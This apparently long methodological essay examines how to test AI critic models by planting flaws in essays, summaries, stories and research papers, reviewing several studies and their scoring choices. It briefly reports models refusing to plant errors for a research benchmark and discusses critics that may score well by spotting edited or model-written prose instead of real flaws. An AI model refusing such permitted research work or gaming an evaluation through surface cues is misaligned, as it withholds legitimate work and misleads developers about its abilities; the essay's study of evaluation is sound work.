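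The best way to decide whether a planted phrase is a fault is to ask a panel of experienced editors. The experimenter shows them both versions of the essay, in random order and without revealing which is the original, and asks which is better and why. The phrase goes into the test only if the editors prefer the version without it and give the phrase as their reason. The reference description is then based on readers' reactions rather than the experimenter's opinion.

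This is close to one of Hume's solutions. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* points out that he offers two standards, the rules of art and the joint verdict of good judges. His good judges have sense, sensitivity and practice, have compared many works, and are free of prejudice. For planted faults the verdict is the safer standard, because the rules only generalise about what has pleased people, and a particular phrase may be an exception.

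A small panel can agree by luck. If five editors have no preference and choose at random, all five will pick the original 1 time in 32, and at least four will pick it 6 times in 32. Out of 100 planted phrases that make no difference, about three would pass if all five votes were required, and about 19 would pass if four were enough. Asking the editors for their reasons should remove some of these, since editors who choose at random are unlikely to blame the same words.

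The stricter rule also has a drawback, because the faults that survive it are mostly blatant. A phrase that 95% of editors would reject has a 77% chance of being rejected by all five, but one that 70% would reject has only a 17% chance. A critic that catches the surviving faults has shown that it can detect what nearly every editor would notice. Its finer judgement remains untested, because editors tend to disagree about subtler faults.

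Editors will sometimes disagree without any of them being at fault. Hume also allowed for such differences, and saw no standard that could settle them. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and some people mind every blemish while others forgive twenty for one fine stroke. If a panel splits in this way, the experimenter should drop the item, because recruiting more editors until a majority appears would only hide the split.

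Raters of prose might agree more if they have a description of the flaw, as McAleese and colleagues' raters of code critiques did, but perhaps only because they accept the description. The panel therefore needs to rate the prose before anyone writes the description.

### Context, and critics that learn the device

The cliché "the beating heart" could be the best thing in an essay. It can show what a pompous councillor is like when the writer quotes him using it, or set up a joke when the writer continues "and it leaks in two places".

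In *Aesthetic Concepts*, the philosopher Frank Sibley (1959) gives a general reason to expect cases like these. He calls words such as "trite", "sentimental" and "lifeless" aesthetic terms because applying them takes some taste, whereas anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can notice that a poem has a regular metre. People support aesthetic judgments by pointing to plain features such as metre, but Sibley argues that no list of these features, however long, guarantees that an aesthetic term applies. For example, regular metre and rhyme can make one poem powerful and another monotonous.

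He contrasts this with ordinary terms such as "intelligent". Playing chess well can count only in favour of calling someone intelligent, never against it, and enough evidence of this sort makes their intelligence impossible to deny. But even if an experimenter lists everything about a phrase, including how often other writers have used it, a reader can still reasonably ask whether it is trite here.

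This rules out a general recipe for planting triteness, but people can still judge whether a phrase is trite in a particular essay. Sibley thinks taste isn't arbitrary and argument about it can be useful, but that people have to look at the particular work, which is what a panel does. The experimenter can also choose texts where a trite phrase is harder to excuse, such as a plain newspaper essay, which has no narrator whose foolishness the phrase might reveal.

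Context matters for objective flaws too. A statement on page 3 that contradicts page 2 is not an error if page 9 reveals that the speaker was lying. A reader who defends that statement can show a doubter page 9, whereas two editors arguing about the beating heart are already looking at the same sentence, so one has to persuade the other.

A more practical worry is that a critic that sees many planted clichés may learn a list of stock phrases and nothing about when they do harm. Sibley describes a man in a similar position, who has no sensitivity to art but works out rules from what other people call delicate and often says the right thing. He is still guessing, and a slight change in the object could make his rules fail without his noticing.

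That slight change can also be used to test the critic. The experimenter pairs each essay that the stock phrase harms with one where the same phrase works, such as the one with the joke about the leak. A critic that flags both has only learned to spot the phrase, while one that flags only the first has at least responded to the context. The panel has to confirm the successful uses as well as the failures, which roughly doubles the work. A critic could also presumably learn to treat quotations and jokes as exceptions, so the test needs new kinds of exception from time to time.

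How much this matters depends on the critic's job. A program that only flags stock phrases may be useful to a writer who knows that is all it does. But it would be a bad source of training signal for a model that writes, because the model could avoid every phrase on the list and still write dull essays that the critic would not flag.

### Merits that are missing

An essay can fail even when every fact is right and every sentence is acceptable. Sibley describes a painting that fails in the same way. It has bright colours and all the other features people associate with energy, but it isn't energetic. Such a painting may be garish or chaotic instead, or it may simply have no character, and seeing that it has none also takes taste.

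An experimenter can't insert an absence into a particular line, but can create one by removing something good. The boy at the crowded kitchen table is probably the most memorable thing in the library essay. Replacing him with "many people who lack space at home" leaves the argument intact but makes the paragraph duller. The edit is small and reversible, and its location is recorded. Art critics often argue by imagining this kind of edit. In one of Sibley's examples, a critic asks people to suppose that the painter had used a lighter yellow and moved it to the right, and to see how flat the result would have been.

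When a vivid detail is replaced with a general phrase, the critic model sees only the duller version. Nothing in "many people who lack space at home" indicates that the original mentioned a boy. A good critique might recommend a concrete example, which a matching judge could accept, but it might equally recommend a better ending or a livelier opening, and both suggestions could be sound. Every text lacks an unlimited number of good things. An assignment can make one of those absences a fault by requiring, for example, an answer to an objection, but no assignment requires a detail as specific as four people at a kitchen table.

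When the planted flaw is an omission, a critic that sees only the altered text has to guess what is missing. An experimenter can avoid this by showing the critic both versions and asking which is better. But the critic then no longer has to find a fault by itself, so its success rate in choosing the better version is not a detection rate.

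## Misleading summaries written by people

Two years before OpenAI's contractors tampered with code, Saunders and colleagues had contractors write summaries with a fault hidden in each. Other contractors then searched the summaries for faults, some with help from a critic model.

The critic, a GPT-3-style model trained to imitate human critiques without reinforcement learning, is long out of date. The experiment is still a useful example of planting flaws in ordinary prose, and its measure is easy to confuse with a detection rate.

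### Summaries of a single topic

The task was topic-based summarization, in which a summary answers a question about one aspect of a passage. In one example, the passage is a short story about a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the question is about its setting. A model's answer was that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, because the narrator ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve".

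The contractors, called labelers, wrote the questions for short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They had to choose topics that a reader couldn't summarize just by searching for a keyword. They also usually included one topic that the passage didn't cover, for which the right answer was a blank.

### Writing the flaws

The labeler who wrote an honest summary for a question also wrote a misleading one. It had to be clearly wrong, but in a way that readers would take a long time to notice. The team asked for severe flaws of different kinds, such as contradicting something hard to find in the passage or omitting an important detail that readers could easily overlook. The labeler then wrote the "intended" critique, usually only one per summary, which served as the reference description.

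Ten of the released examples suggest that labelers interpreted these instructions loosely. In five, the misleading summary is the honest one with a word, phrase or sentence changed. Three are short replacements, such as "Earthquakes can't be predicted". The other two are blank, although the passage covers the topic. A blank answer is a severe flaw, but nobody needs long to notice it. (The ten may not be typical, because the team drew them only from cases where every labeler with help had used at least one of the critic's comments.)

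The mix of alterations matters because a set with many blank answers would produce a higher detection rate than a set of one-word changes. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a later talk, also says that the mix matters a lot in tampering generally, and that it is difficult to make alterations resemble natural mistakes.

### Searching with and without help

Each question had three summaries. The team's best model wrote one, and a labeler wrote the other two, one honest and one misleading. Six other labelers, who hadn't seen the passage, each reviewed one summary, so each summary had one reviewer with help and one without. The passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, or very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. The team chose long passages because it expected help to make more difference with them.

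Reviewers with help saw up to eight comments from the critic after duplicates were removed. Beside each comment was a score estimating how helpful it was. Reviewers could adopt a comment with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of the comments they adopted.

All reviewers had to list as many faults as they could. They gave each a severity from minor to critical and a category:

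- coverage, for missing information;
- accuracy, for wrong information;
- coherence, for poor or confusing writing;
- other.

There was no time limit. The team told reviewers to take long enough to find every possible fault at least 90% of the time.

Reviewers who were given suggestions listed more faults in all three kinds of summary. Saunders and colleagues recognised that these reviewers might simply have accepted bad suggestions. They could check this with the misleading summaries, because the writer of each one had recorded at least one fault in it. The writer compared the reviewers' critiques with the intended critique and judged whether the others were valid.

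| | With the critic | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who found the intended flaw | 45% ± 5 | 27% ± 5 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 71% | 73% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.96 ± 0.09 | 0.62 ± 0.07 |
| Valid critiques per summary that were also new | 0.24 ± 0.06 | 0.18 ± 0.05 |

The first row is good evidence that the extra critiques weren't all mistakes. The ± figures are one standard error, so if the two groups' errors are independent, the 18-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points and a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 32 points. Help probably made a difference, but the experiment was too small to establish how much. The difference in the last row is well within the noise, so there is little evidence that the critic helped people find valid faults that the author hadn't already recorded.

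Help also increased the number of invalid critiques (false alarms or other bad comments), even though the share of valid ones barely changed. If the shares and the averages cover the same critiques, reviewers made about 1.35 critiques per summary with help, of which about 0.39 were invalid, and 0.85 without help, of which about 0.23 were invalid.

In an Alignment Forum post titled *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former colleague of the team calls this the cleanest of the study's evaluations but finds its control for time unsatisfying. Reviewers spent about as long with help as without, and in an earlier trial both groups averaged 6.3 minutes. But reviewers chose when to stop, and those without help might have found more if they had kept going. OpenAI's announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), concedes that the task isn't hard for people, who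 need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary.

### One planted error

One question asked for the duties of Azerbaijan's Prosecutor's Office and its Ministry of Internal Affairs. According to the honest summary, the ministry's work includes preventing offences by the police service and ministry staff. The labeler changed "police service" to "judges" in the misleading version. The intended critique was that the passage gives the ministry no authority over judges.

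The reviewer without help wrote that the summary left out other duties of both bodies. This was a fair complaint, since a reviewer of the honest version listed some of the missing duties, but it wasn't the planted flaw. The reviewer with help adopted a comment in which the critic denied that the ministry was responsible for preventing offences by judges and ministry staff.

That comment identifies the planted flaw but probably goes too far, because the honest summary also mentions ministry staff. The matching judge has to decide whether a partly correct comment should count.

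The writer who planted the error called it minor, despite the instruction to plant severe flaws, but the reviewer who adopted the comment called it major. Both reviewers gave the summary 5 out of 7, so finding the planted flaw made no visible difference to the rating.

The honest summary, which served as the control, also contained an error. It listed "protecting ordinary citizens" among the prosecutors' duties, but a reviewer pointed out that the article doesn't. The misleading version repeated this claim, and neither of its reviewers objected.

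### A critic, or a person with a critic

The 45% is the success rate of people who were shown a critic's comments. It isn't the critic's detection rate, because a reviewer could find the flaw without the critic's help or reject a correct comment.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a reviewer finds the flaw unaided with probability *u*, and that with probability *k* the critic reports it and the reviewer accepts the comment. If the two are independent, the chance of success with help is:

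*u* + (1 − *u*)*k*

With *u* = 0.27 and a result of 0.45, *k* is about 0.25. The critic may have reported 25% of the flaws and reviewers accepted every correct comment, or it may have reported 50% and reviewers accepted half. Reviewers with eight comments to read may also search less on their own. If they stopped searching altogether, *k* would have to be 0.45.

The released data could settle this. They include the critic's comments and the intended critiques, so a matching judge could count how often at least one comment reported the planted flaw. This would give a detection rate for a critic with up to eight attempts, which is a more generous test than allowing it one.

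Which measurement a developer needs depends on how the critic will be used. If it will advise human raters, its accuracy alone can't show whether it will help them. Jain and colleagues found that the effect also depends on how much of the critic's work the raters see. People can also filter out a critic's mistakes. OpenAI reports that people using CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT produced by itself. If a critic's output is used directly to train another model, nobody filters out its mistakes, so its own detection and false-alarm rates matter more.

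Saunders and colleagues ran one test without reviewers, in which a model had to pick the honest summary from each pair of honest and misleading summaries. In one version, the model directly estimated how likely each summary was to contain a fault. In the other, it wrote critiques of each summary and used the estimated helpfulness of the best one. The direct estimate was more accurate, even when the model could choose from many critiques.

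The model could apparently sometimes tell that a summary was bad without usefully explaining why. But the team acknowledges that the helpfulness score may have favored nitpicks over severe faults. The model might also have based its direct estimate on superficial clues. In the released examples, several misleading summaries are much shorter than the honest ones, and a model could learn to rate short answers poorly without finding any error in them.

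### Whether an omission is an objective flaw

Most of the critic's comments were complaints about missing coverage. These are harder to verify than a claim that the summary has "judges" where the article has "police service".

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, a system for finding omissions in summaries of hospital records, separate the question of whether a fact is in the summary from whether it belongs there. When an experimenter deletes a sentence, the record of the edit can show whether a fact is missing, but whether the fact belongs in the summary depends on what readers need.

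One of the released examples, a question about the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury, shows the difficulty. The honest summary lists several responsibilities, and its last sentence gives the division's total as almost 50. The labeler made the misleading version by deleting that sentence, and called the omission a major flaw because readers wouldn't know that the list was only a small part of the total.

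Neither reviewer of the misleading version mentioned the missing total. The model's own summary also left it out, and neither of its reviewers complained. The reviewer without help gave that summary 7 out of 7. All four reviewers may have missed a real flaw, or they may have thought the list was enough for a short summary. Counting the omission as an undetected flaw assumes the author was right to consider it one.

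Studies of summarization suggest that such disagreements are common. In *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019), people summarized news articles and marked the sentences they had relied on. Without guidance, at least three of five people agreed on an average of 0.6 sentences per article, out of about 17. When the summary had to answer three set questions, the average rose to 1.4.

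A set topic therefore helps, which favors the task that Saunders and colleagues chose, but people still disagree. In *ASPECTNEWS* (2021), five people selected the sentences in news articles that were relevant to a given topic. All five agreed on only 6.8% of the sentences in the resulting data, and about a fifth were selected by only one person. People were often unsure how notable something had to be to be included, so the researchers kept the disagreements in their evaluation instead of computing a consensus.

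Expert readers disagree too. Lin and colleagues asked two doctors to review 250 possible omissions that their system had flagged. At least one doctor confirmed 56.4% of them as clinically meaningful, but both confirmed only 28.4%. Neither doctor had treated the patients, and doctors who had might have agreed more.

Experimenters need to test for omissions too, because they are among the most common faults in real summaries. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patient records in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only five unsupported claims.

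Using a second model to judge whether an omission matters is a doubtful solution. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' judgments of which information is important are largely consistent but match human perceptions only weakly. If a critic flags a fact missing from a summary and a second model also rates that fact as important, both may be applying a standard that human readers don't share.

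A safer method is to ask several readers which facts the answer must contain, before they see any summary, and to delete only a fact that nearly all of them name. For the question about the Treasury, they would probably name the budget and taxation. If few of them named the total number of responsibilities, the experimenter would have to delete a different fact.

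## Flaws inserted by language models into stories and papers

Saunders and colleagues paid people to write every misleading summary. This gets expensive with longer texts, because a person has to understand a research paper before planting a good error in it. In more recent experiments, language models insert the flaws. A model can alter hundreds of papers in the time a person needs for a few, but some of its edits don't introduce a flaw and others are too easy to catch, so much of the remaining work is checking the edits.

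### Making a plot hole

Sclar and colleagues planted the plot holes described earlier with a program they wrote called FlawedFictionsMaker, which used GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo. The program had the model write a consistent alternative version of a story, rather than add a contradiction directly, and then put the original opening back so that it contradicted the rest.

One of the stories is about Philip Eckert, a recluse in Vermont who disappears from his farm. The program would have handled it roughly as follows (steps 2 and 3 are a reconstruction from the finished story):

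1. Split the story into three acts. The first describes Eckert's solitary life.
2. List the facts in the first act and score each from 1 to 4 for its importance to the later acts. Keep only facts that score 2 or 3, because negating a trivial fact changes nothing later and negating a central one makes nonsense of the story. One fact of middling importance is that Eckert never talks about himself.
3. Rewrite the whole story so that this fact is false and everything else fits. Eckert is now talkative, and after he vanishes his neighbors trade theories based on what he told them.
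4. Join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. The man who never spoke of his own affairs has now been telling his neighbors personal stories for years.
5. Discard the failures. The program drops a story if the rewriting left the second or third act unchanged or made more than five changes. It then shows a model the altered lines and asks whether they contradict the story. The story survives if the model says yes in at least four of five attempts.

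At least three people then judged each surviving story, and a majority had to agree that the error was real. They accepted 207 of about 300 stories, or 70%. The model had already approved each of the rejected plot holes at least four times out of five, even though it was given the exact lines to check.

The annotators first had to pass a screening test. Half of its examples were ones ChatGPT got wrong, which helped the researchers spot applicants who were using a model. The checking cost $6,500, or about $19 per story.

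The annotators saw the proposed error and a model's explanation of it, so they were judging an argument. This is easier than finding a flaw, and it leaves more room for persuasion. A majority of three is also a fairly weak test. If each annotator independently has a 30% chance of accepting a doubtful plot hole, a majority accepts it 22% of the time, while all three accept it only 3% of the time. The doubtful complaint about Sir Launcelot's aloofness passed this check.

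### What critics found in the stories

Sclar and colleagues mixed the 207 flawed stories with 207 untouched ones. The stories averaged 731 words. A critic had to decide whether each story contained a continuity error and, if so, quote the lines that introduced it and the lines they contradicted. The researchers also made a set of 200 longer stories, averaging 2,703 words.

In the table, a critic "located" a planted flaw if it quoted at least one correct line of each kind. The false-alarm figures and the students' 48% follow from the researchers' published precision and recall.

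| Critic | Short stories: flaws located | Short stories: false alarms on untouched stories | Long stories: flaws located | Long stories: false alarms on untouched stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (medium effort) | 32% | 2% | 12% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 31% | 33% | 64% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (extended thinking) | 72% | 41% | 46% | 70% |
| Nine English students | about 48% | 12% | – | – |

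These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current critics, but the pattern of errors is more useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the students were each right 76% of the time about whether a story had a flaw. But the model caught more of the flaws and also reported flaws in many more stories that had none. The students' mistakes came mostly from overlooking details.

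The researchers' main score combines the two kinds of mistake, which can hide what a critic is doing. A program that never reports an error gets 0.50, because half the stories have none, and the students got 0.68. With more time to reason, o3-mini located twice as many flaws (25%, up from 12%), but its score fell from 0.52 to 0.47 because its false alarms rose faster, from about 7% of untouched stories to about 31%.

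Longer stories were much harder. The best combined score was o1's 0.53, barely above the 0.51 a model would get by never reporting an error. The comparison with short stories is imperfect because the long stories were all fairy tales and the lead author checked most of them alone. But even within the short set, 13 of 14 models did significantly worse on longer stories, though the correlations were weak (between −0.1 and −0.2).

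One reason may be that a contradiction involves at least two sentences. A story of 50 sentences has 1,225 pairs to compare, and one of 200 sentences has 19,900. The researchers also used a small model to check every pair of sentences for contradictions. It reported an error in every flawed story but located only 2% of the planted errors. Sentences that seem to clash in isolation often make sense in context, for example because time has passed between them.

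### Placing errors in a paper's argument

Statements in a research paper differ in importance, so altering them at random mixes serious errors with trivial ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues ran into this problem in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) when they asked GPT-4.1 to contradict randomly chosen sentences. The model sometimes reversed a claim in the abstract and sometimes changed a minor implementation detail.

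They therefore had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, draw a graph of each paper first. Each node is a point the paper makes, such as a claim, a piece of evidence or an experimental detail, along with the exact passage that makes it. A point's distance is the number of links on the shortest path from it to a main claim, so main claims have distance 0. In the essay about the Marsh Lane library, the main claim is that the county should pay for the roof. The point that downloads can't replace the library would be at distance 1, and the point about the four people who need the kitchen table would be at distance 2.

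For each paper, the team picked one point at random at every distance. GPT-4.1 rewrote the paragraph to contradict that point, and each new paragraph went into a separate copy of the paper. The resulting Contradiction Benchmark has 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from machine-learning conferences. One edit removed a symbol from a formula. The symbol stood for an adjustable number that scaled the information about each item's position, and the rest of the paper still described this information as scaled.

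Four reviewing systems wrote ordinary reviews of the altered papers. Teo and colleagues built one, which reads a paper three times, first to outline it, then to take detailed notes, and then to write the review. It wrote four reviews per paper, and a contradiction counted as caught if any of the four reported it. It caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system.

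The new system used Claude Sonnet 4, while the older ones used OpenAI's models, so the comparison mixed the effect of the model with the effect of the method. When run with Claude Sonnet 4, one of the older systems improved considerably but remained well behind the new one, so both the model and the method made a difference.

Detection generally fell with distance from a main claim. The team takes this as evidence that distance is a good measure of severity, but it shows only that distant contradictions are harder to catch, or that reviewers are less likely to mention them. There are several other possible reasons for this:

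- Authors usually repeat a main claim in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so changing one statement of it creates several clashes. A minor detail may appear only once.
- If no other passage depends on that detail, the edit creates a slightly different paper with no contradiction in it, and a critic that ignores the change is right.
- Minor details are often in appendices. For this test, the team ran only the part of its system that reads the main text, so it had no chance of catching a contradiction in an appendix.

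An experimenter could separate severity from visibility by asking readers who don't know the distances how much each error matters. The readers should also name the passage that each altered statement contradicts. If they can't find one, the experimenter should drop the item.

### Errors that the planter couldn't find

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, tried to make their errors hard to detect. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 work separately on 623 papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference. Each model listed a paper's main claims, then planted one error to undermine each claim. It could edit several passages to keep the text consistent.

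In early trials, the models sometimes inserted superficial or stylistic mistakes. The team revised the instructions to require a conceptual flaw that fits the surrounding text and that a reader can detect from the paper alone. The models also occasionally refused to write false science.

The same model that planted the errors then filtered them:

| Errors remaining | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
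| Generated | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After removing those the model judged invalid | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| After removing those it judged too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| After removing edits to passages the program couldn't find in the paper | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| After removing those the model found when it searched for them | 1,560 | 632 |
| After removing papers that no longer compiled | 1,287 | 468 |

In the search, the team gave a fresh copy of the model the altered paper, told it that the paper contained an error, and discarded any error it found. The team then kept one error per paper from each model's set, which left 713 errors, 448 by Gemini and 265 by GPT 5.

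Three researchers checked a sample of 59 errors inserted by each model. They judged 53 of Gemini's valid and 57 of GPT 5's. The others only restated an assumption or pointed out a limitation that the paper already had. The models' own validity check had removed about 1% of the errors, so people were again stricter than the models. At the rates in the sample, nearly 8% of the benchmark would be invalid, and a critic that caught every real error would score about 92%.

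Five critics then searched the papers. Each could return up to ten passages, with the most serious first, and got credit if one matched a passage affected by the error. GPT 5 did best overall, at 39.1%. The table gives the results separately for each planter:

| Critic | Found, errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Found, errors by GPT 5 | Passages usually listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 44.0% | 30.9% | 9 |
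| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% | 4 or 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 13.6% | 4 |

The leading critics also made the most guesses. When only the first passage each model flagged in a paper was counted, GPT 5 found 9.0% of the errors and Grok 4 found 8.8%, so someone checking one suggestion per paper would have done about as well with either.

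GPT 5's errors were harder than Gemini's for every critic. Xi and colleagues suggest that GPT 5 may plant subtler errors or that Gemini may have filtered out fewer easy ones. The second explanation looks plausible, since GPT 5 rejected about four in five of its own errors as too easy, while Gemini rejected only about one in six of its own. The team could test this by having each model filter the other's errors.

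Filtering out errors that a model finds should make the test unfair to that model, as Phang and colleagues found with older tests. In principle, the effect could be larger here than in the code-tampering study, because one success was enough to discard an error, whereas that study rejected a bug only if the critic found it in all three attempts. If a model's chances of finding the draft errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would find 50% of the draft errors but only 33% of those left after filtering.

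The results show little sign of such a large handicap. GPT 5 led DeepSeek by 4.7 points on Gemini's errors and by 2.6 points on its own errors. Gemini was slightly behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 by almost the same amount on both sets. The critics may have tended to miss the same errors, in which case the filter would have made the test harder for all of them. However, these gaps in score are small enough to be partly due to chance, and the team was right to rank the critics without the results where the same model was planter and critic.

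The 39% in this study and the 70% in the Contradiction Benchmark were measured differently, so the gap isn't evidence that critics improved between 2025 and 2026. Xi and colleagues threw out the easy errors and asked for a list of suspect passages. Teo and colleagues gave their system four reviews in which to mention an error, and the 70% covers only main claims.

### Unrecorded changes

Models often change more than they need to when they insert a flaw. The altered story about wartime refugees has branches blooming in the wrong season, but it also has morning mist and crisp morning air in a story that opens in the afternoon. The record of the flaw covers both errors, so a critic can get credit for either. But finding a flaw is easier in this story than in one with a single wrong detail, and the result can't show whether the critic would have noticed the blossoms if they had been the only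 error.

The model also seems to have added a sentence to the altered Launcelot story that calls his role in escorting Guenevere "a testament to his unmatched skills". The sentence doesn't contradict anything in the story, and the explanation of the plot hole doesn't mention it. A critic might reasonably call it padding, but would get no credit for this if the experimenter counted only the recorded flaw.

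The simplest safeguard is to have a program list every sentence that differs between the original and the flawed version. The experimenter can then restore any sentence that didn't have to change to create the flaw, and ask a person whether the remaining changes have introduced other faults.

A list of edits can miss some effects of the flaw. If a model changes the stated purpose of an algorithm, an untouched sentence about its running time may become false. Xi and colleagues therefore had a fresh copy of the planting model read the whole altered paper and name every passage the error affected. They counted any of these passages as a correct answer.

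### When the edit shows

Edits to prose, like edits to code, can leave traces. The narrator of the Eckert story has a dry, old-fashioned voice, and reports that a search threw no light on the old man's "whereabouts or whyabouts". Soon afterwards, "the community was abuzz", with everyone "chiming in". A reader familiar with the prose of language models might pick out this sentence by its style, without remembering that Eckert never talked about himself.

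Teo and colleagues had people rate 50 of their contradictions for signs like these. The raters found that 34% didn't follow coherently from the surrounding sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-written. With so few examples, the true shares could plausibly be 22% to 48% and 3% to 19%, respectively.

AI-sounding prose is an accidental clue that has nothing to do with the error. A sentence that contradicts its neighbors will read incoherently, and a critic that flags this has found a real fault. But the critic needs only one paragraph to find it, so its success is little evidence that it can compare distant parts of a paper.

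Teo and colleagues point out that awkward edits should make a test easier, so a system that still does badly must be weak. This is a fair reading of low scores, but it doesn't justify trusting high scores or comparisons between critics, because one critic may be better at spotting awkward edits and no better at spotting errors.

Letting the model that plants the flaw adjust several passages might make the result less awkward. The people who checked the errors in *FLAWS* saw no surface inconsistencies, although they used a different rating scale. But a thorough model may remove the contradiction along with the awkwardness. FlawedFictionsMaker avoids this by rewriting the whole story consistently and then restoring the original first act.

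The answer format also matters, because a critic in *FLAWS* can get credit for quoting an odd-sounding passage without identifying what is wrong with it. Sclar and colleagues also required the critic to give the earlier lines that the passage contradicts, which are harder to find from style alone.

### Untouched text as the control

In the test by Sclar and colleagues, people wrote all of the clean stories, while the flawed ones contain sentences written by a model. A critic could therefore separate the two groups perfectly by detecting the model's prose, without understanding any of the plots. It might also have memorized the originals, which are old stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. With a research paper, a critic with web access could find the published version and compare it with the copy it was given.

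Sclar and colleagues acknowledge the risk that models would already know the original stories. They argue that this is unlikely because the models often reported flaws in unaltered stories, which a critic that recognized those stories would not have done. This argument applies to the critics they tested, but not to a critic trained on the same kind of data.

In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as a critic by rewarding it for correctly answering yes or no to whether a story had a plot hole. Its accuracy on held-out stories rose from 57% to 89%. When they also penalized long answers, accuracy reached 94% with answers of six tokens, just enough for a yes or no in the required format.

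The students, who had about 15 minutes per story, scored 76%. It would be surprising if a small model that wrote out no reasoning had learned to find plot holes so much better than they could. It may have learned to recognize edited stories instead. A yes-or-no score can't distinguish these explanations, and the held-out set had only about 62 stories. Another small model, Qwen 3 4B, reached 65% after training, so any clue in the prose was not obvious enough for every model to learn. Requiring the trained critic to quote the contradictory lines would be a good test of what it had learned.

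Another option is to make the controls from the consistent rewritten stories in step 3, as Sclar and colleagues did for an alternative set. Each control has the same second and third acts as its flawed counterpart, so a critic can't use the rewriting model's prose in those acts to tell them apart. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well with these controls as with the untouched stories, which suggests that they weren't relying on that prose.

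A trained critic could still tell these controls from the flawed stories, because only the controls have the model's edits in their first acts. The researchers also had GPT-4o add an explanation to each flawed story to resolve the contradiction. Both critics did much worse on this set. They may have been reacting to the edits, or they may have been right that the explanations didn't work. Nobody had verified either set, because that would have meant searching each story for any contradiction.

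A harmless edit, the control suggested earlier for code, would be easier to verify because it only requires comparing two short passages. In prose, the planting model could reword the same passage at about the same length without changing any facts. In the Eckert story, for example, the neighbors could still be abuzz with theories, without the claim that he had told them about his life.

Suppose a critic objects to that passage in 60% of the flawed stories, 25% of the harmlessly reworded ones and 10% of the untouched ones. The flaws themselves account for 35 points, the difference between the flawed and reworded stories. Comparing the flawed stories only with the untouched ones would give 50 points, because it would also count the 15 points that come from the model's wording.

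## Scoring the critiques and reading the numbers

The experimenter has to make several decisions to turn the critics' free-form comments and the record of planted flaws into a result. Some of these decisions can change which critic scores highest.

Suppose an experimenter has 100 flawed essays like the one about the library roof, but longer, with about 20 sentences each. In every essay, one altered sentence creates an objective flaw. Two critics review these essays and their 100 clean controls. On the flawed essays, the terse critic makes 160 comments and the wordy critic makes 800. (All the figures for these two critics are invented.)

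### When a comment matches a flaw

In one essay, the altered sentence reads: "The next library is six miles away, and a bus goes there every Saturday." According to the fact sheet, no bus goes there at weekends. A critic might comment on this sentence in at least four ways:

- "The fact sheet has no weekend bus."
- "Check the bus times."
- "If there is a bus, six miles isn't far, so this point weakens your argument."
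- "This sentence is clumsy."

The first comment matches the planted flaw and the last is about something else. The other two are harder to score. A writer who checked the bus times would find the mistake, but the critic may have had no reason to suspect one. The comment about the argument describes a real effect of the edit but accepts the false claim, so a writer who followed it might cut the sentence without learning that it was false.

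I would count a comment only if it states what the error is. The experimenter can record the two doubtful comments as partial matches and report the detection rate with and without them.

Many experiments use easier criteria. The table shows how often each critic would meet three of them on the flawed essays and on the clean controls.

| What the critic has to do | Terse: flawed | Terse: clean | Wordy: flawed | Wordy: clean |
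|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report that the essay has a serious fault | 66 | 14 | 97 | 93 |
| Criticize the altered sentence (in the control, the original one) | 55 | 6 | 81 | 34 |
| Make the complaint in the reference description | 48 | 0 | 62 | 2 |

The wordy critic's 97 is worthless because it also reports a serious fault in nearly every clean essay. Its 81 is inflated too, because eight comments spread at random over 20 sentences would hit the altered one 40% of the time.

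Sclar and colleagues scored the same answers by the first two criteria, detection and location. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4-turbo were each right 57% of the time about whether a story had a plot hole. When a correct answer also required quoting the right lines, GPT-4-turbo's score fell only to 0.55, but Llama's fell to 0.38. The researchers used location as a substitute for explanation because free-form explanations are hard to evaluate even when the right answer is known.

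Scoring whether a critic located the flaw is also difficult, because an omission leaves no sentence to quote and the experimenter has to decide how much of a passage the critic must quote. Xi and colleagues had a program count the word changes needed to turn the critic's passage into the recorded one. They accepted the critic's passage if the count was less than half the length of the longer of the two.

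The sentence about the bus has 14 words. If a critic quoted only the last six, "a bus goes there every Saturday", it would score 1 − 8/14, or 0.43, which is a miss. A critic that quoted the whole sentence because it was clumsy would score 1. Xi and colleagues also asked a model whether the passages corresponded and accepted a match from either test, so the short quotation might still count.

Even when the judge compares explanations, its instructions can change the result. Teo and colleagues ran their review systems on 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn, and used the authors' retraction comments as reference descriptions. One comment mentioned only a flaw in Lemma 9. The judge rejected a review's objection that the paper did not convincingly establish Lemma 9, because it had been told to accept only "exactly the same problem".

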